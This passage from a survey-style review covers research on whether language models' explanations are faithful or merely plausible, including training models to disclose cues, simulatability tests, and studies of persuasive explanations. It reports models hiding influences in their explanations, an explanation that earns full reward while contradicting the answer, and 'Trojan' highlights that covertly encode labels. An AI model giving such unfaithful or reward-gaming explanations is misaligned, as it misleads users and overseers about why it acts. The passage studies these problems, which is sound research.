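The gains on the training tasks are large. The paper describes the transfer to new datasets as consistent, but there was almost none for random words. Training on one kind of insertion helped little with the other. The paper emphasises one exception, a correlation of 0.178 for Llama, but its text and results table are inconsistent about which kind of insertion that model was trained on.

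In a separate experiment, Cheah fine-tuned the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. When the insertions were random words, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the truth rose from 0.24 to 0.55. Yet when explaining an answer, these models still did not mention the insertions they could now detect. A model can evidently learn to report an influence when asked directly without reporting it in its ordinary explanations.

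Cheah contrasts this reward with that of MARIO, an earlier system that rewards a rationale for helping another model reach the correct answer. Cheah argues that such a reward favours plausibility over introspection and may teach a model to hide its biases. The argument is sound. Suppose the correct answer is B, but the model picks C because the user's teacher chose it. An honest explanation would mention the teacher, but that would not help another model reach B. A good argument for B would earn a higher reward, even though the model did not answer B. Rewarding support for the correct answer may still produce better arguments, but it can't show what the model relied on.

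### Predicting the model from its explanation

A more general test, called simulatability, is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do on other inputs. In the UNIREX user study, people guessed the prediction that the highlights were supposed to explain. For language models, the task is usually to predict the output on a different, related input, and another language model often does this instead of a person.

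*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures the share of the possible improvement that an explanation provides:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the fraction by which explanations reduce a predictor's errors, so raising its accuracy from 80% to 84% is a gain of 0.2. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations helped the predictor more than explanations from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contained some information specific to the model that wrote them.

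Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one dilemma about a car, GPT-5.2 let four men die rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved, although anyone who believed its plausible explanation would have predicted that it would not.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares explanations from an attribution method with explanations that models wrote themselves. Three models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini then tried to predict their answers to another question about the same passage. The attribution method found the sentence or word that had most influenced an answer, and a fixed template turned it into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the increase in exactly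 correct predictions, in percentage points, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential word, quoted | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent paraphrase of the attribution | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's explanation, written after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning, written before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

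The single words did not help at all, which is a reason to doubt one-word targets like those of Doi and colleagues. Even when a word has a real effect on one answer, a reader may learn little from it about the next. However, the tasks were different, and it is probably easier to learn something from "hate" in a tweet than from one word of an encyclopedia article.

The large gains for quoted sentences and step-by-step reasoning are harder to interpret. The prompts printed in Hong and Roth's paper give GPT-5 mini both questions, the model's first answer and the explanation, but not the passage. An explanation that repeats part of the passage may therefore help because it contains the answer to the next question. For Llama, quoting random sentences raised accuracy by 4.5 points, so extra text accounts for some of the 16.9-point gain but apparently not most of it.

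To check the step-by-step reasoning, the researchers gave GPT-5 mini a different model's reasoning, which still produced 79% to 98% of the original gain. So most of the information in the reasoning was about the passage, which any competent model would have used, and a smaller part was about the particular model. With DeepSeek-R1 as the predictor, the gain for Llama's reasoning was 17.9 points, but the gain for quoted sentences shrank to 3.9.

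None of these explanations came from models trained to explain themselves. Doi and colleagues left simulatability to future work, so it is unknown whether their training would help a reader predict the model's behaviour.

### Plausibility was not measured

Doi and colleagues, Cheah, and Hong and Roth did not measure plausibility, so their results can't show whether it rose or fell, but there are hints in both directions. For tweets, an annotator would also choose many of the words in the successful explanations, such as "hate" and "love". Cheah's training made explanations shorter and rewarded them for citing odd insertions, which readers may find less convincing. In Hong and Roth's experiment, fluent paraphrases were much less useful than a stiff template that quoted a sentence, but nobody rated how convincing either was.

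Plausibility would not be hard to measure, because both training studies used sentence pairs from the collection that e-SNLI annotates. The researchers could compare the words in the models' explanations with the human highlights before and after training.

### A model that changes while it learns to explain itself

Training targets based on a model's behaviour can go out of date, because training can change the model's answers. Cheah determined which insertions mattered before training began and did not update the results, so an explanation might be true of the original model but false of the trained one. The paper is also inconsistent about which model's answers the final scores use.

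Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, avoided the problem by always explaining the original model. They added a hint such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions and trained a copy of Qwen3 8B to say how the original's answer would change without it. Training raised the copy's exact-match accuracy from 8.9% to 83.4%. A Llama model trained on the same explanations of Qwen reached 58.1%. A different model can therefore learn much of the skill, but Qwen's advantage suggests that it also drew on something internal.

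A user needs an explanation of the current model, however. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3 8B on explanations of its original behaviour while a second loss held its answers close to the original ones:

L = L_explanation + λ · KL(original answers, current answers)

The answers still changed somewhat. On test questions where the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that might flatter the user, and 63% for refusals. Without the second loss, the explanations matched the old behaviour better.

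Guo and colleagues also copied internal activations from one prompt into another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. Across the positions they tried, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the second loss. This is good evidence that the explanation used some of the same computation as the answer, which agreement with a human rationale could never show. But each model learned about only one kind of cue.

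Training can also make explanations true by changing the behaviour they describe. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) had a model state a rule for how it handles a type of request, then rewarded agreement between the rule and its responses. When they trained the explanations, another model's success at predicting refusals from the rules rose from 36% to 92%. When they trained the behaviour instead, the failure rate on a test of harmful requests fell from 15.0% to 0.5%. Finding a shortcut requires training the explanations and removing it requires training the behaviour, but a measure of agreement alone can't show which of the two changed.

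### Passing the test without a full account

An explanation may need little content to receive the reward, as one of Cheah's examples shows. The question is what Remy, who is in a hurry to give directions, will want to do next. Inserting "tutorially" into one of the options changed Llama's answer from giving organised directions to making sure the directions were accurate. The trained model explained that Remy would continue "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". This explanation contradicts the answer, but it received the full reward because it contains "tutorially".

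The tests also miss influences that overlap. In the earlier toy predictor, which gives "great" and "Spielberg" equal weight, removing either word leaves the label unchanged. If "Spielberg" were the insertion, Cheah's reward would count leaving it out of the explanation as correct, although the word supplied half of the evidence. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a changed answer may be due to chance rather than the edit, because a language model may answer the same prompt differently on different runs. Doi's team and Cheah prevented this by always taking the most probable next word during testing, but users often run models with some randomness.

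The clearest evidence that such training can be narrow comes from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), which rewarded a model's reasoning if it helped another model predict the first model's answer to a changed question. In one version, the change was to remove a cue such as a professor's opinion. A monitor then judged from the reasoning whether the cue had mattered, and its score counted both missed influences and false alarms. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this score rose by about 35 points. In the other version, a language model wrote varied follow-up questions, and accuracy at predicting the answers rose by only 2 points. The two measures are not directly comparable, and the follow-up questions were chosen because the predictor was likely to misjudge the model. Still, learning to disclose a cue's influence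 is evidently much easier than learning to explain an answer in general.

The improvement did not extend to cues that argue against an answer, even though these differ from the training cues only in direction. An auditor who tested the model only with persuasive cues would have overestimated how much its reasoning discloses. Li and colleagues advise checking such self-reports with experiments on the model whenever the stakes are high. The experiments should include kinds of influence left out of training, because a well-trained model's reports are most likely to be wrong about those.

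## Whether agreement with human rationales is worth training for

Researchers train models to match human rationales to get a more accurate classifier, explanations that people can follow, or evidence of why a model made its prediction. The two sides of the debate disagree less than they seem to, because the main objections to plausibility as a training target concern the explanations and what they are evidence of, while the best results in its favour concern the classifier.

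### An explainer that aims to convince

The sharpest objection comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, in the paper that describes the "Iran" review. They call a select-then-predict model's highlight a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information about the label in a form users don't expect, as L2X's single pixels did. In a film review, an extractor could signal the label by selecting commas for one label and full stops for the other.

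To test whether such codes were possible in practice, Jacovi and Goldberg used a second network to predict the first model's output from only the positions of the selected words. On IMDb film reviews, it was right 69.1% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model and 54.2% for FRESH, compared with 50% for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because always choosing a model's most common prediction can do better. They also acknowledge that the models' own predictors may not have used the positions.

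Neither method needs human highlights, so this experiment doesn't show that rationale supervision causes Trojan explanations. Such supervision might even prevent some of them, because an extractor that has to mark what people mark can't freely select commas. Jacovi and Goldberg still reject plausibility as the remedy. People give explanations to teach, to let others check their reasoning, to assign blame or to persuade. A user who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, but training for plausibility rewards the system for persuading. The conflict matters most when the model is wrong, because a convincing explanation then hides the error. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider pursuing plausibility an ethical issue.

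Their main example is hypothetical, but the UNIREX user study includes a real one, where A2R+P highlighted words from a scathing review and predicted that the review was positive. The argument applies most clearly to models with a separate extractor, because the extractor's rationales can become more convincing while the predictor stays the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg's alternative is to make the system work in the way that users assume when they see its explanation. Users may take a highlight for a summary that the system made before deciding, or for evidence that it chose afterwards to support its decision. A select-then-predict model guarantees neither, because the extractor may have settled on a label before it selected any words. They propose a different order, called predict-select-verify:

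1. The predictor labels the complete text.
2. A selector chooses a highlight to support that label.
3. The system checks that the predictor gives the same label when it sees only the highlight.

The toy classifier has weights of 2.0 for "Spielberg", 0.5 for "enjoyable" and −1.0 for "boring". It labels "Spielberg has made a boring film" positive, but "boring" alone gives a negative label, so the check rejects "boring" as a highlight. For "Spielberg has made another enjoyable film", the check accepts "enjoyable", which alone gives a positive label with a confidence of 0.62, even though "Spielberg" supplied four-fifths of the log-odds. The check therefore rejects highlights that contradict the prediction but accepts plausible ones that omit the main reason. Jacovi and Goldberg guarantee only that the highlight supports the decision, not that it is complete.

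### Understanding and trust

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, argue that optimizing explanations for plausibility is sometimes harmful and never makes a model easier to understand. In their study of brain tumour grading, neurosurgeons preferred heat maps that missed part of the relevant region to ones that marked areas outside it, because they couldn't make sense of the extra areas. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the form of the explanation, since a heat map shows where the model found something important but not what it found. A caption naming the feature could make even an unexpected region understandable, whereas a map trained to resemble a doctor's would just stop showing them.

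A later version of the paper makes a weaker claim, that familiar features are enough to make an explanation understandable but are not necessary. Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a lay person may find an explanation convincing because of its technical terms, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is flawed.

Their argument about trust is stronger. People expect a good explanation to accompany a good decision, and training that makes every explanation plausible breaks this connection. Suppose a doctor either accepts an AI system's answer or falls back on their own. Let *h* and *m* be the accuracy of the doctor and the system alone, and let f_r and f_w be the shares of the system's right and wrong answers that the doctor accepts. If the doctor is equally accurate in both cases, the accuracy of the pair is

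t = h + m(1 − h)·f_r − h(1 − m)·f_w

With *h* = 0.8 and *m* = 0.9, a doctor who accepts 95% of all answers reaches an accuracy of 0.895, slightly worse than the system alone. If wrong answers come with less plausible explanations and the doctor accepts only half of those answers, the pair reaches 0.931. Jin and colleagues prove that the pair cannot beat the better of the two if plausibility is unrelated to correctness. Their proof assumes that acceptance depends only on plausibility, although real doctors also compare the answer with their own reading of the scan. Given this result, explanations that look worse when the system is wrong are still a better target than plausibility itself. Ying and colleagues' results suggest that faithful explanations have this property more often than unfaithful ones.

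Jin and colleagues' data are less convincing than their argument. In 744 decisions, doctors agreed with the system an estimated 94% of the time when they rated its explanation above 5 out of 10, and 77% of the time otherwise, after adjustment for case difficulty. Jin and colleagues treat this difference as an effect of plausibility, but doctors may also rate an explanation more highly because they already agree with the answer.

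They also compared 16 attribution methods on the same tumour classifiers and found a correlation of 0.84 between a method's average plausibility and its number of misleading explanations. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the probability of the correct label by more than 0.75. Under this definition, a method with higher plausibility scores will usually produce more misleading explanations, so the correlation adds little to the argument.

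Randomised experiments are a better test of persuasion. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates hard science and maths problems along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 57.3% of them, while those who also saw an argument for each answer accepted 66.0%.

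Palod and colleagues call such arguments persuasive but not informative, though their figures are more favourable than that. Acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.9% to 75.0%, while acceptance of wrong answers rose only from about 53% to 58%, judging by the reported accuracies. Arguments both for and against the answer worked better, with acceptance of wrong answers at about 47%. Each group had only 25 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

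Explanations can also make people overconfident about the model itself. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. When they saw its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The explanations in these two experiments did not come from models trained specifically on human rationales, so the experiments show the general risk of convincing explanations but don't measure how much rationale supervision adds to it.

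### Changing the classifier and leaving the explainer alone

In the later version of their paper, Jin and colleagues accept that human rationales can help a model learn better features. They object only to using plausibility to choose or train the method that explains the model. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) defend their method on similar grounds in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. They train the classifier on human rationales but explain it with unmodified LIME or SHAP, so in their view nothing in the system learns to persuade the user.

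Their rationale loss compares the words people marked, *r*, with random selections of words from the same text, n_1, n_2 and so on. If g is the classifier's score for the correct label, the loss for one text is

L_rationale = −log [e^g(r) / (e^g(r) + Σ_j e^g(n_j))]

The loss is small when the marked words support the correct label much more strongly than the random words do. In the toy review where "great" is the human rationale, if "Spielberg" is the only randomly selected word and the score is the log-odds, the loss is 4.02 when the weights on "great" and "Spielberg" are (0, 4), 0.69 when they are (2, 2) and 0.02 when they are (4, 0). This loss pushes the predictor's own weight onto "great", which the loss for a separate extractor does not do.

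Resck and colleagues minimized w·L_task + (1 − w)·L_rationale for a range of values of *w* (30 in their main example). They then looked at the test results and chose by eye a classifier with a good balance of accuracy and plausibility. The table shows how each chosen classifier differed from one trained on labels alone. Changes in accuracy and AUPRC are in percentage points, and a negative change in sufficiency is an improvement. DistilBERT and BERT-Mini are small versions of BERT, and the third classifier uses word counts.

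| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy | AUPRC (LIME) | Compr. | Suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| HateXplain | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | −0.05 | −0.40 |
| HateXplain | Word counts | −9.35 | +6.96 | −0.10 | −0.13 |
| Movie Reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Movie Reviews | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Movie Reviews | Word counts | +0.56 | +0.85 | +0.01 | 0.00 |
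| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Tweets | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.01 | −0.06 |
| Tweets | Word counts | +0.24 | +0.40 | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Plausibility rose in every row, usually by about one point and with little loss of accuracy. The exception is the word-count classifier on HateXplain, which gained seven points of AUPRC and lost more than nine points of accuracy. Because Resck and colleagues chose the classifiers from the test results, the smallest gains may not recur on new data.

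The claim that faithfulness survives is weaker. Sufficiency improved in seven rows, but comprehensiveness fell in six. Resck and colleagues emphasise that the improvements in sufficiency were much larger than the falls in comprehensiveness. However, their loss trains the classifier on fragments much like those that sufficiency uses, so the score could improve even if the classifier processes complete texts as before. LIME also relies on texts with words deleted, so the same problem could affect the plausibility scores.

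The classifiers may also have changed little because Resck and colleagues trained only the final layer of each language model. They acknowledge that removing a network's shortcuts requires updating most, if not all, of its weights. But they also report that the method can improve accuracy on data unlike the training data, which is better evidence of a real change than either faithfulness score.

Their reply to Jacovi and Goldberg succeeds on one point. LIME has no parameters that could be trained to match annotators' preferences, and the loss doesn't act on its scores, so training doesn't directly push LIME toward misleading explanations. But intending to improve the classifier doesn't make an explanation of it faithful, and the experiments don't settle whether LIME's explanations are.

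### Which parts of a rationale help a classifier

Copying human rationales as closely as possible may not be the best way to improve accuracy. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, first gave ordinary BERT classifiers only the words that people had marked. On MultiRC, accuracy rose from 68.1% with the full text to 73.9%. It hardly changed on FEVER (90.2% to 89.4%) and fell sharply on e-SNLI (89.7% to 73.9%). Human rationales therefore seemed most useful on MultiRC.

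Carton and colleagues then removed marked words from the MultiRC rationales and, separately, added irrelevant ones. The advantage over the full text lasted until they had removed about 40% of the marked words, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. An ordinary rationale loss, however, penalizes missing a useful word and including an irrelevant one equally.

Some rationales also lacked the information needed to answer the question. One MultiRC question is whether Mandy likes "making pictures of baseball". The annotator didn't mark the words "making pictures of flowers", which show that the answer is false. The classifier got 26% of the examples wrong when given only the human rationale, and it got 27% of those right when given the full text. Carton and colleagues describe these rationales as sabotaging the model, but this overstates the harm, since they chose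 examples that the classifier got wrong with the rationale.

They started with a select-then-predict model and a weighted version of the usual rationale loss:

L = L_task + (λ/n) · Σ_i (1 + c·a_i) · CE(a_i, â_i)

Here *n* is the number of tokens, a_i is 1 if a person marked token *i* and 0 otherwise, and â_i is the extractor's score for it. CE is the cross-entropy between the two. With *c* = 0, this is ordinary rationale supervision. With *c* = 4, a marked token has five times the weight of an unmarked one, so the extractor learns to leave out fewer of them. Carton and colleagues tested this change along with three others:

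- The extractor selects whole sentences instead of single tokens.
- The predictor sees the complete text, with a tag on each token to show whether the extractor selected it.
- Training ignores a human rationale if the predictor can't give the correct label from it.

The table gives label accuracy, with the token F1 between the model's rationales and the human ones in brackets.

| Model | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
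|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Select-then-predict, no human rationales | 67.2 (22.2) | 88.3 (22.6) | 88.9 (40.6) |
| Select-then-predict, ordinary rationale loss | 67.0 (46.5) | 90.7 (68.4) | 87.8 (58.7) |
| Best combination of changes | 71.2 (57.1) | 91.5 (81.2) | 90.1 (59.6) |

On MultiRC, the ordinary rationale loss more than doubled agreement with human rationales but left accuracy slightly below that of ordinary BERT. Higher agreement alone was therefore not enough to raise accuracy. The best combination raised accuracy by 3.1 points and also had the highest agreement, so the two didn't conflict.

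Choosing the best of 72 MultiRC models favours a lucky result. But higher weights for marked tokens, whole sentences and tags were each associated with an average gain of 1.2 to 1.7 points across those models, so luck probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. Ignoring insufficient rationales did not help on any dataset, possibly because it left too little training data. Training a version on random rationales would show how much of the gain came from what people had marked. The same control changed the interpretation of HINT and SCR.

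The tags improve the classifier's accuracy but make its explanation less reliable. A predictor that receives the complete text can still use words that weren't selected, so Carton and colleagues say that the rationale gives only a "weak guarantee" that the prediction used it. Their most accurate models are a good argument for training on human rationales, but the highlights from those models are worse evidence of the reasons for a prediction than the highlights from an ordinary select-then-predict model.

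### Credit for giving reasons

A plausible rationale can still be useful without such evidence. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) separates three achievements: predicting a decision, producing a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. The paper is about language models that explain people's decisions rather than the models' own. For example, a model might predict which gamble a person will choose and write that the person was avoiding a loss. If the prediction is right, the model deserves credit for the prediction and for giving a sensible reason. But a system that predicted the choice by some other means and then added a textbook reason would do equally well on both counts.

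To show that an account explains people's choices, researchers would have to specify what it is supposed to describe and test it against alternative accounts. If the claim is that people are especially sensitive to losses, researchers could present the same outcomes as gains or as losses and see whether choices change as the account predicts. Even a successful test would support the account only for the kinds of decision it covered. Wang accepts that plausible reasons are useful for communication and for suggesting hypotheses, which is also a fair defence of training models to write them.

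Wang treats faithfulness to a model's own computation as a separate question. In UNIREX, a separate extractor trained only for agreement produced plausible highlights alongside accurate predictions, but the highlights played no part in those predictions. High scores for accuracy and agreement therefore show that a model's predictions are accurate and its rationales plausible, but not that the rationales explain how it reached its predictions.
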